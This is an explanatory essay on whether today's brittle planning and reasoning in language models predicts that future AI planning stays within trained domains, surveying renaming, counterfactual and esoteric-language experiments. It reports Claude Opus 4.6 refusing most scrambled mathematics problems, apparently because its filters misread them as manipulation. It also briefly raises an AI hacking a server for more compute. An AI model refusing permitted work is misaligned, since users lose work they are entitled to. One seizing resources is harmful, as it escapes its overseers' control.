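# Whether brittle reasoning in today's AI models predicts that future planning will stay within trained domains

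## The argument from brittleness to safety, and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often solve a familiar kind of problem but fail on an unfamiliar version of it. Researchers call this weakness brittleness. Much of the evidence for it comes from planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Some people have concluded from such failures that AI systems of this kind will not be able to plan across enough domains to be dangerous.

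The usual test is Blocksworld, in which one hand moves toy blocks between a table and a few short towers. Suppose the blue block sits on the orange block and the goal is the reverse. This takes four moves: unstack the blue block, put it down, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the blue one. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave the leading models of the day 600 such puzzles, with three to five blocks each. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of them. The researchers then posed the same problems in a different vocabulary, in a version called Mystery Blocksworld. Picking up became "attack", putting down became "succumb", and a block that lay on another block now "craved" it. The prompt spelled out every rule in the new words, so the puzzle above still took four moves: feast object b from object c, succumb b, attack c, overcome c from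 b. Claude 3 Opus solved none of the 600. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions, because its search does not use the meanings of the names.

That was in September 2024, and the situation has changed considerably with newer models. The inference from weak reasoning to safety had already been published that August, in a University of Bath press release titled *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024). The release describes a study with the Technical University of Darmstadt on whether models can complete tasks they have never come across. The team attributed the models' successes to instruction-following, memory and command of language. According to the release, larger models are "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills", and the technology therefore remains controllable and safe, though people can still misuse it.

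A similar idea appears in safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify deploying a system. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that developers have so far relied mainly on inability arguments, which hold that a system is acceptable because it cannot do the harmful thing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists "bounded reasoning" among the internal features that limit a model's risk. A developer who relies on that bound needs to know whether it will change.

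### How a language model is trained

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. In post-training, they teach the model to follow instructions and, increasingly, to work through problems at length before answering. Earlier progress came mostly from bigger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more of it has come from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

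The post-training method that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name. It requires a stock of problems and a program that can check answers. The model writes one or more attempts at a problem. The program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and awards 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the quantity that this procedure maximises:

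$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

Here x is the problem, y an attempt, π<sub>θ</sub> the model in training and r the checker's verdict. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference version of itself.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that RLVR works only on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as code that has to compile or a proof that has to pass a formal verifier. Mathematics and programming meet this requirement easily, but persuading a supplier to deliver earlier does not, unless the task is made quite artificial.

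All of this material together, with the frequency of each part, makes up the model's training distribution: the range of inputs and tasks the developers trained it on. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, give the idea a mathematical form. They measure how far a test lies from training by total variation distance, which is the largest gap, over all possible sets of cases, between the probability that training gives to the set and the probability that the test gives to it. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

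$$R_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}) + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where R is the average error, B the largest possible error on a single case and n the number of training examples.

The inequality puts a ceiling on error near the training data. Once the distance reaches one half, the ceiling is at least as high as the worst possible error, so even excellent performance would be consistent with the theorem. The inequality therefore doesn't show that skill falls with distance, which has to be tested by experiment. The distance measure is also too coarse to be very informative about a general-purpose model. Blocksworld puzzles are a minute share of such a model's training text but make up the whole of a Blocksworld test, so the distance is close to 1 even before any blocks are renamed. Calling a task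 out-of-distribution (OOD) is therefore informative only if one also specifies what is unfamiliar about it, such as its symbols, rules, length or environment. Zhao and colleagues themselves divide the distance into task, length and format.

### Plans, domains and the software around a model

Planning, in the sense that matters for safety, is choosing a sequence of actions because of its expected outcome. A model that repeats a memorized solution to a puzzle outputs a plan but is not planning in this sense. Planning and recall can produce the same output, so researchers change the puzzle to tell them apart.

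A domain is a family of tasks that share objects, actions and rules. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a freight domain, in which trucks are located in cities, packages can be loaded onto trucks, and driving moves a truck between connected cities. A task specifies the details, such as a package in Paris that has to reach London, and a plan for that task is to load, drive and unload. In the safety debate, people use the term more loosely, so chess and software engineering also count as domains, though nobody could write out the rules of software engineering in a file.

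By this definition, Mystery Blocksworld belongs to the same domain as Blocksworld, because only the words differ. Claude 3 Opus therefore failed inside a domain, not at its edge. This complicates any inference to domain-confined planning, meaning planning that works, or is attempted, only inside the domains a system was trained to plan in. The observed boundary followed a change in vocabulary, and such a boundary might be much narrower than a domain or might have little to do with domains.

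An environment is an interactive task with its own actions, rules and reward, such as a simulated computer on which the model has to repair a faulty program. Developers use environments for training and testing. A harness is the software that connects the model to a task. It determines which tools the model has, what it can store between steps and what it sees at each step. The same model can perform better in a better harness, so a test score reflects both the model and the harness. Elicitation is the broader term for the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to bring out a model's abilities.

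### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms the argument from brittleness to safety has four premises.

1. Current competence is distribution-bound: high on familiar versions of a task, and lower as tasks move away from the training distribution.
2. This shows that the models lack a general planning procedure, one that would work on any problem whose rules the prompt states.
3. Future systems will share the lack.
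4. A system that plans only in trained domains will not plan in the ways that make AI dangerous.

The conclusion is that risk from AI planning stays confined.

The sceptic's first premise is an observation about scores, and the second is a claim about mechanism. *PlanBench* (2022), the test suite from the Arizona State group behind the Blocksworld experiment, moves from one to the other in a single sentence. Renaming hurt the models, so their earlier successes were "more likely due to pattern matching rather than reasoning", since reasoning should have survived the change. A procedure that works on structure alone ignores names, and these scores depended on names, so structure alone did not produce them. This inference is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the models failed at planning or at an earlier step. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi,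 2026) distinguishes the combinatorial difficulty of a problem from the difficulty of interpreting the symbols that describe it, and a model could fail to interpret the symbols while having some competence at the combinatorial part.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premise 3 is a forecast, and premises 1 and 2 are offered as evidence for it. A critic can therefore accept every experimental result about today's models and still reject the argument. Conversely, a sceptic who lost the dispute over premise 2 might still defend premise 3 on other grounds, for instance that nobody will find a way to train for planning where no program can check the result.

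Premise 4 links the technical claims to harm, and it has two problems. First, confinement to trained domains is reassuring only if those domains are harmless, as chess and freight are. Programming is among the easiest subjects for RLVR, and skill at programming overlaps with skill at breaking into computers. Second, "will not plan" could refer to capability, which is what a system can do when it tries, or to propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to choose. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing for the safety of advanced AI, illustrates the difference with a diamond that is safe from a robber either because the robber is an infant who cannot walk or because the robber is an adult who does not steal. These are different grounds for confidence and require different evidence. A failed puzzle is evidence about capability, but much of the debate over confined planning concerns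 propensity. For example, in an online dialogue, Gillen and mattmacdermott ask whether an AI that can carry out a long research project would also think of hacking a server to get more computing power.

### The counter-view

Opponents of the argument usually accept premise 1, at least for the models that the experiments covered, but deny premises 2 and 3. They think a low score on a renamed puzzle reflects a stage in these systems' development, and that the general procedure is either already present in weak form or will develop. Corrêa and colleagues argue that the latest generation of models has overturned the older consensus, which they describe as the view that language models are sophisticated pattern matchers.

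One proposed cause of the change is scale. On this view, models with more parameters and data learn more abstract patterns, and a sufficiently abstract pattern no longer depends on the words "block" and "table". If that is right, the weakness should shrink as models are scaled up, even if nothing else about their training changes. Another proposed cause is reinforcement learning on reasoning. Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can reinforce habits such as checking a step or backing out of a dead end, and those habits might also help in domains where the model wasn't trained. Corrêa and colleagues think this kind of training probably explains the improvement within OpenAI's GPT series. The test of this second explanation is whether the gains transfer from mathematics and code, which a program can check, to tasks that a program cannot check.

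The remaining candidate is training across so many environments that memorised solutions no longer suffice and the model learns something more general. A sceptic can accept this without giving up premise 1, because a model trained on ten thousand environments may still be bound to its training distribution, however large that distribution is. The difference between a general planner and a system with very many trained domains is a serious question for the theory of machine reasoning, but it may matter less for safety if those domains come to include the ones where planning is harmful.

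### Brittle now, brittle always, and safe

People on both sides often conflate three claims: that the models are brittle now, that models of this kind will always be brittle, and that brittleness makes them safe. The first does not imply the second, and the second does not imply the third. A permanently brittle system can still do harm by acting confidently on a bad plan or carrying out a plan that a person supplied.

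Valmeekam and colleagues, who are among the best-known sceptics about planning in language models, show why the claims need separating. They held that the standard models of 2024 worked by "approximate retrieval". But in the same paper they treated OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, as a different kind of system that might escape this limitation, so they did not claim that brittleness was permanent. They did not find brittleness comforting either, and wrote that a general reasoning system that keeps making incorrect plans with confidence has no place in safety-critical settings, which is close to the opposite of the third claim.

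Zhao and colleagues come closer to the second. They hypothesize that how well step-by-step reasoning works depends on the distance between training and test data, not on architecture or scale. If so, we should expect larger models to keep failing on tasks far enough from their training data. The hypothesis does not address whether those failures are harmless.

The third claim has defenders. In the University of Bath release, Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author of the study, calls the fear that a model will do something unexpected and dangerous "not valid". Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, is more cautious in the same release. She says the results do not mean that AI is no threat at all, only that the evidence does not support the supposed emergence of the complex thinking behind certain threats. Tayyar Madabushi has since co-authored a paper with a narrower claim. In *Neither Stochastic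 Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025) attribute the skills of language models to extrapolation from training data, guided by the prompt, and they limit the claim to models that only read and write text. They expressly do not extend it to the systems that premise 4 is about, namely models with tools and agentic systems, which act over many steps.

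## Distribution-bound competence and how altered tasks measure it

The first premise of the argument from brittleness is that a model's competence depends on how close a task is to the model's training distribution. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so researchers test the premise indirectly. They take a task that models do well, alter it, and compare the two scores. How to interpret the comparison depends on what they altered and whether the new task is inherently harder.

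### Two measures of the loss

The variant gap is the difference between the two scores, and the retention ratio is the share of the familiar score that survives:

$$\text{variant gap} = S_{\text{familiar}} - S_{\text{altered}} \qquad\qquad \text{retention ratio} = \frac{S_{\text{altered}}}{S_{\text{familiar}}}$$

The point gap between two scores and the ratio between them can disagree about which model is more brittle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 90% on a familiar puzzle and 60% on an altered version, while model B scores 10% and 2%. A is more brittle by the gap, at 30 points to B's 8, but B is more brittle by the retention ratio, since it keeps only a fifth of its score while A keeps two thirds.

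Both measures can mislead. The gap can never exceed the starting score, so reporting only gaps makes weak models look robust. The ratio is misleading when a model can guess, because lucky guesses count as retained skill. The altered score may matter more than either measure to someone who wants to know what a system could do in an unfamiliar situation. Model A, for example, has the larger gap but still solves the unfamiliar puzzle more than half the time.

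### What an experimenter can alter

Mystery Blocksworld renames the symbols of a task and changes nothing else. An experimenter could instead change the rules, for example by letting the hand lift two blocks at once. Another option is to keep the rules and make the problem longer, with twenty blocks instead of five. The most drastic change is to set a task in a different domain, with objects, actions and rules the model has presumably never practised.

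Renaming the terms in a puzzle is a weak test of planning. If a model's score drops, as happened with Mystery Blocksworld, the cause may be a failure at some step other than planning. A model that succeeds may have recognized the old puzzle under the new names, translated it back and recalled a solution without planning. Results on longer problems are also ambiguous, because these problems require more bookkeeping as well as more search. A model that plans soundly may still lose track of the blocks after many steps.

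Changing the rules tests planning more directly, provided the task requires a sequence of actions. A new rule changes the outcomes of actions, and the experimenter can pick cases where the remembered plan now fails, so a model has to work out the consequences to succeed. A wholly new domain also tests planning, and comes closest to the situation the safety argument is about. But it has no familiar version to compare with, so a low score could reflect poor planning, ignorance of the subject or a hard task.

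Most of the experiments below altered arithmetic, logic or mathematics problems, and only one altered planning problems. The others are evidence about premise 1 in general and bear on planning only by analogy.

### Counterfactual tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic statement of the method in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They describe a task as a function $f_w: X \to Y$ that maps an input to an output under a "world" $w$, meaning the conditions that people normally leave unstated. For addition, $w$ includes the number base. Changing $w$ while keeping $f$ produces what they call a counterfactual task, which requires the same general procedure but has different answers. They built counterfactual versions of 11 tasks, including running computer programs, judging chess openings, placing guitar chords and drawing.

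Ordinary addition can be paired with addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second column counts nines instead of tens. To add 27 and 46 in ordinary arithmetic, one adds 7 and 6 to get thirteen, writes 3, carries 1 and ends with 73. In base 9, thirteen is one nine and four ones, so one writes 4, carries 1 and ends with 74. Both sums use the procedure of adding columns from the right and carrying the overflow. A model that has learned this procedure should do about equally well in either base, while a model that has memorized ordinary two-digit sums will answer 73 even in base 9.

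A model could also answer 73 because it did not process the instruction about the base. The researchers therefore paired each counterfactual task with a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the altered rule. For base 9, they asked for the next integer after a given one. In base 9, the integer after 18 is 20, not 19. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 passed this check 90% of the time, but its accuracy on addition fell from 98.2% in base 10 to 38.6% in base 9.

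The table gives GPT-4's scores, in percent, on six of the tasks when it was prompted to reason step by step. The gaps and ratios are calculated from these scores.

| Task and alteration | Familiar | Altered | Variant gap | Retention ratio | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 59.6 | 0.39 | 90.0 |
| Running Python programs, with list positions counted from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 48.7 | 0.34 | 90.9 |
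| Judging whether chess openings are legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 34.2 | 0.61 | 100.0 |
| Placing objects on a map, with north and south swapped | 98.0 | 71.0 | 27.0 | 0.72 | 100.0 |
| Naming a note of a famous melody, in another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 19.4 | 0.70 | 94.3 |
| Logical deduction, from premises that defy common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 16.1 | 0.84 | 97.4 |

The chess result is worse than its ratio suggests, because half of the openings were legal and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 beat that by 38 points on the original task but by less than 4 on the altered one. Performance fell least on the logic task. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because they made the premises absurd by replacing words, such as "dogs" with "headphones". A model can reverse that substitution and reason about dogs, but it can't do the same with base 9.

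They also varied the difficulty, and in the card game SET the two measures supported opposite conclusions. A player looks for three cards that are either all alike or all different on each of four attributes. The altered rule required two cards to share a number and the third to differ. When GPT-4 was given two of the cards and had to find the third, its accuracy fell from 100% under the original rule to 61% under the altered one. When it had to find all three, its accuracy fell from 15% to 3%. The harder task had a smaller gap (12 points instead of 39), which suggests a smaller loss, but a lower retention ratio (0.20 instead of 0.61), which suggests a larger one.

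Some of the evidence points specifically to the training distribution. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 and 60.2% in base 8, which programmers use, but 56.5% in base 11 and 38.6% in base 9, which are closer to base 10 but hardly ever used. How often a base appears in text seems to have mattered more here than how close it is to base 10. Closeness also mattered for guitar tunings, where scores mostly fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one.

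Anthropic's Claude 1.3 fell much further in base 9, from 98.7% to 0.9%. But it passed the comprehension check less than half the time, so it may have failed partly because it did not understand the instruction.

GPT-4 still did better than chance on most altered tasks, and models that were stronger on the familiar versions were usually stronger on the altered ones too. The researchers concluded that reasoning and reciting coexist along a continuum.

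A follow-up test by Wu and colleagues bears on premise 2, the claim that models lack a general procedure. When the prompt included sixteen worked examples, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, against 99.9% in base 10. They stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off, but it is at least as striking that the examples closed about four fifths of the gap without further training. A system with no general method for adding columns should not have been able to do this, so the first score probably understated what GPT-4 had learned.

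### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

An alteration can also introduce a demand largely unrelated to the skill being tested. A dispute about letter analogies centered on this problem. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles had reported that GPT-3 solved many text-based analogies about as well as people. Two teams, Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and separately Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, then tried analogies in a shuffled alphabet and found that the GPT models did considerably worse. They took this as a sign that the earlier success had depended on similarity to the training data.

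One shuffled alphabet contains the runs k w b f z t and q a h v g m. If q a h v becomes q a h m, what does k w b f become? The last letter has moved two places along the shuffled alphabet, from v past g to m. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is k w b t.

The Los Angeles group replied that such a problem requires counting positions in a list, which language models were known to do badly. To separate counting from analogy, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, let a version of GPT-4 write and run short programs. It used them mostly to look up the positions of letters, without being told to. GPT-4 did clearly worse than the 196 human participants without this tool, but with it the difference was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 matched people only at a modest level, still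 getting 50 of the 120 problems wrong. In 23 of those errors it followed a different rule that also fitted the example, and Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar share of such errors among people's mistakes.

One cluster of errors supports the counting explanation. Ten problems required GPT-4 to extend a sequence with a letter two places further on. In nine of them, it assumed a step of one without using code to find the interval, and got the answer wrong. It used code in the other problem and answered correctly.

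However, Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually reasoned at length before answering. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the tool. To address the concern that GPT-4 might have seen the published problems in training, they also tested it with a freshly shuffled alphabet and got nearly the same results.

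Familiarity still matters even if the reply is right. In the ordinary alphabet a model needn't count, because it has seen many times that d follows c. The shuffled alphabet took that knowledge away, and the score fell. The dispute is over which skill was distribution-bound. If it was counting, the lower score doesn't support the critics' conclusion about analogy, and inferring a lack of planning from a failed planning puzzle risks the same mistake. The question comes up again with EsoLang-Bench, a test of programming in deliberately obscure languages.

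### School arithmetic with new numbers

The best-known study of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test of word problems for schoolchildren, into templates, generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Changing the names had little effect on scores, but changing the numbers lowered them more. Scores fell further as the researchers added clauses to the problems. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the range of scores on the new versions, as one would expect if some of the originals had leaked into the training data.

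Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most quoted result by adding a remark to problems that sounded relevant but had no bearing on the answer, which lowered scores by up to 65%. They suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. Yet changing only names and numbers made a negligible difference for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested. The hypothesis may still have been true of GPT-4o, but that part of the experiment gave little support for it.

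Newer open-weight models, which anyone can download, still have some trouble when the numbers in a problem are changed, though how much is hard to tell. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) used a program to change the numbers in GSM8K questions while keeping the underlying calculation. In one original question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. In the rewritten version, she sells clips to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, for a total of 36. On 732 rewritten questions, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 87.8%, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6% and Google's Gemma4 31B 74.2%. All three scored above 96% on two sets of shorter and more regular problems.

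Barker and colleagues report drops of 12, 19 and 26 points on GSM8K. They measure these drops from 100% because they rewrote only questions that GPT-OSS had originally answered correctly. The other two models had no such perfect score. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 83.0% on the full sample of original questions, and its drop from that score is about 2 points instead of 19. The true drop is probably between the two, since questions that GPT-OSS can solve are likely to be easier than average. The proper baseline is each model's score on the original versions of the same 732 questions.

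The 12-point figure may be too high even for GPT-OSS. If one selects questions that a model got right once, some of those answers were lucky, so the score will tend to fall on a second attempt even if the numbers in the questions stay the same.

### Scrambled competition problems

Reformatting a problem mostly caused small losses for the leading models of early 2026. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues took problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, and scrambled the text in 13 ways. Some versions swapped words, for instance by stating mid-problem that "most" means "least". Others spelled every word backwards, interleaved two problems letter by letter, or wrote the text into a grid to be read up one column and down the next. The numbers, logic and answer stayed the same. Where the scrambling needed explaining,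 the researchers stated the rule in plain English in the prompt and told the model to restore the text before solving the problem.

Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro across the 13 versions. Gemini had particular trouble with text that ran through the grid in columns. It scored 65% on the 2024 problems in that layout, compared with 99% when the text ran in rows.

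Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped by 52% on the altered problems. Golikov and colleagues examined the outputs and found that the drop came mainly from Claude refusing most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to trick the model into misbehaving. If so, the score mostly measures Claude's tendency to refuse, and its ability to solve the problems remains unknown. The size of a drop alone doesn't show whether a model failed the altered problems or refused to attempt them.

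Accuracy did fall sharply for several open-weight models, by an average of 53% for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B and 47% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, and on some versions models solved nothing. Golikov and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of such models is overfitted to standard text. Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. Language models process text in tokens, which are chunks of several letters, so scrambling a word turns it into unfamiliar tokens, and the models may have trouble reading a problem before they start the mathematics. The researchers also capped each output at about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong. On one version, which laid the text around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing, so many of its attempts probably reached the cap.

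In a further experiment, they left the problems unscrambled and changed only the length of the session. They gave each model several problems in a single prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when it was given alone, while the commercial models held up better. The final problem was still a familiar one, so a long task can lower a score even when every part of it lies well within the training distribution.

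GPT-5.4's result is hard to reconcile with a strong form of premise 1, under which any departure from familiar text should hurt performance. It is weaker evidence of general reasoning, because the newer models may well have been trained on these problems. The problems date from 2024 and 2025, and competition mathematics is a standard subject for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If a model already knew a problem, solving the scrambled version shows only that it can unscramble the text.

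### Renamed planning problems

The most tightly controlled renaming experiment on planning itself dates from October 2026 but used an old model. Debnath and colleagues gave 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2024. They then replaced a quarter, half, three quarters and finally all of the names of actions and predicates with meaningless strings. Predicates are the terms that describe a state, such as one block being on another. The conditions, effects, goals and length of the shortest plan stayed the same. A program checked each plan by carrying it out step by step.

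| Share of names replaced | Valid plans, out of 40 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

The variant gap at full renaming is 27.5 points, and the retention ratio is 0.59. Every row uses the same 40 problems, so differences in problem difficulty cannot explain the drop. Refusals cannot explain it either, since the model always attempted a plan. More and more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions the rules did not allow at that point.

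With only 40 problems, the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval is 52% to 80% for the first row and 26% to 55% for the last, so the two overlap slightly, and the small rise at the end is not meaningful. The problems were also easy, since the median solution in the pool they came from took four moves. The model could write at most 2,048 tokens, which left it little room to reason.

The experiment shows that one model's planning depended on vocabulary, even though the structure of the problems stayed the same. The dependence was only partial, since the model still solved 16 problems when every action and predicate had a meaningless name. The result is no guide to frontier models, whose performance on obfuscated planning has changed a great deal from one generation to the next. A study's date can be misleading, because a paper from late 2026 may describe the abilities of a model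 from 2024.

### Harder for the model or harder for anyone

All of these comparisons assume that the altered task is no harder than the original, which is often hard to verify. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own tasks. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10, and base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of. To name a note of a melody in an unusual key, many musicians would first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. A drop in performance on such a task could come from the extra step rather than from reliance on the familiar version.

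Debnath and colleagues controlled for difficulty better than most, since renaming leaves the search problem unchanged. But a problem that is no harder for a search program can still be harder for a reader. A person planning with meaningless strings must keep looking up what they stand for, and will probably make more mistakes than one planning with "pick up" and "put down".

The obvious remedy is to give people both the original and the altered task. For example, if people's scores fell from 95% to 80% and a model's fell from 95% to 75%, 15 of the model's 20 lost points would need no explanation specific to models. Few researchers do this. Golikov and colleagues call their scrambling trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they didn't test anyone. Wu and colleagues suppose that people could adapt to the altered conditions given enough time, but they didn't test this either.

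In tests by Webb and colleagues, people solved clearly fewer of the shuffled-alphabet problems when the rule skipped a letter than when it moved to the next one. We would probably say that the harder version strained their attention or patience, and nobody concludes that people lack a general capacity for analogy. Premise 2 draws that stronger conclusion about language models from much the same kind of evidence. To support it, a sceptic would need to show that the model's performance drops more than people's does, and that the drop persists when the model has the time and tools a person would have.

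## Whether a failure shows a missing skill or missing means

If someone failed to write a program in a language they didn't know, without a manual, paper or a computer to test it on, we would not conclude that they couldn't program. Premise 2 is a similar inference about language models, that their failure on altered tasks shows they lack a general planning procedure. Whether this follows depends on what resources the models had when they failed.

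### Five causes of a failure

A model may fail an unfamiliar task because it has no general procedure for such tasks, which is the explanation in premise 2. But a model with such a procedure may also fail because it knows too little about the new setting, or because it runs out of room to keep track of its work or write out a long answer. It may make a wrong guess that it would have corrected if it could have tested the guess. Or it may refuse the task or stop halfway. All five causes produce the same low score, so an experimenter has to change the conditions to tell them apart.

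| Possible cause | What the experimenter can change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge of the setting | Add a manual, and check that the model understands the rules | The score rises with the manual, or the model fails the check |
| Too little memory or output length | Allow stored notes, longer answers or a more compact form of answer | The score rises, or the errors came close to the limit |
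| No way to test a guess | Let the model try out its attempts and see what happens | The score rises with the number of trials |
| Refusal or early stopping | Read the outputs and reword the request | The outputs decline or break off instead of giving wrong answers |
| No general procedure | Provide all of the above, on small problems that have a solution | The score stays low |

An experimenter can confirm directly that a model lacked knowledge, room to work or feedback by supplying what was missing and seeing the score rise. The experimenter can conclude that the model lacks a procedure only by ruling out other explanations, so that diagnosis is less reliable when the search for them is less thorough.

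This search is a matter of elicitation, so a success is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. A model that fails to solve a new problem might have succeeded with a better prompt or harness. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals of scrambled mathematics problems are one example, and the ARC Prize Foundation got very different scores from a single model on its ARC-AGI-3 games by changing the harness.

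### Eighty problems in five obscure languages

Two studies of models programming in unfamiliar languages, published three months apart, show how much working conditions can affect a model's performance. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) gave five leading models 80 short programming problems in esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use. The problems ranged from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list.

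Brainfuck, the best known of the five languages, has eight one-character commands. They move a pointer along a row of cells, raise or lower the number in the current cell by one, read or print a character, and repeat a stretch of code. It has no variables. A program reads the number 12 as the characters 1 and 2, and a cell holds at most 255, so a program that adds 100 and 200 cannot store the answer in one cell. Befunge-98 arranges commands on a two-dimensional grid, Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays. Unlambda also has no variables and builds everything from functions.

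Models have probably seen little code in these languages. Sharma and Chopra counted public projects by topic label on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

Each prompt contained documentation for the language and a description of the problem. A program had to pass all six tests to count as a solution. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python. The best result in an esoteric language was GPT-5.4's 9 out of 80 (11.2%) in Befunge-98. No model solved any problem beyond the 20 easiest in these languages, and none solved any in Whitespace.

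When Sharma and Chopra added three worked examples to the prompt, scores rose by 0.8 percentage points on average, much less than GPT-4 had gained from worked examples in base 9. Drawing eight answers per problem instead of one also helped little, so bad luck didn't explain the failures. When GPT-5.4 could see the expected and actual output and revise its program up to five times, it solved 5 Brainfuck problems instead of 2.

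In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote code that the interpreter (the program that runs it) accepted, but the code often produced the wrong result. In the other three languages, between 70% and 100% of its attempts were not valid programs. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models lacked basic familiarity with the languages, and that extra rounds of revision could not make up for this. This looks like strong support for premise 2, because the models scored 100% in Python and had the manual, but still could not apply the same algorithms in these languages.

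### The same problems with a workspace

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (June 2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave the same 80 problems to coding agents, which are models in a harness that lets them edit files and run commands. The researchers dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow, leaving four languages. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Its first row is GPT-5.4's best result in the earlier study, with the mean calculated over the same four languages.

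| Model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, without a workspace | 0 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
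| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4's score rose from 5% to 99.7%. Both studies used the model at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, and the languages had not become more common between the two, so scarce training data cannot by itself explain the earlier failures. Two repeat sessions gave nearly the same scores, and GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 solved only one or two fewer problems per language in a different harness.

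Several conditions changed at once, however.

| | EsoLang-Bench | Agent study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | None; the model returned its program as text | File editing and a shell, in which the agent could run Python |
| Trying out code | At most five rounds, with expected and actual output shown | Unlimited runs on inputs of the agent's choice, then three graded submissions that returned only the number of tests passed |
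| Memory | Each problem on its own | One session for all 80 problems, with files kept throughout |
| Output length | 32,000 tokens per response | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Instructions | Language documentation | A reference card with useful patterns and common mistakes |

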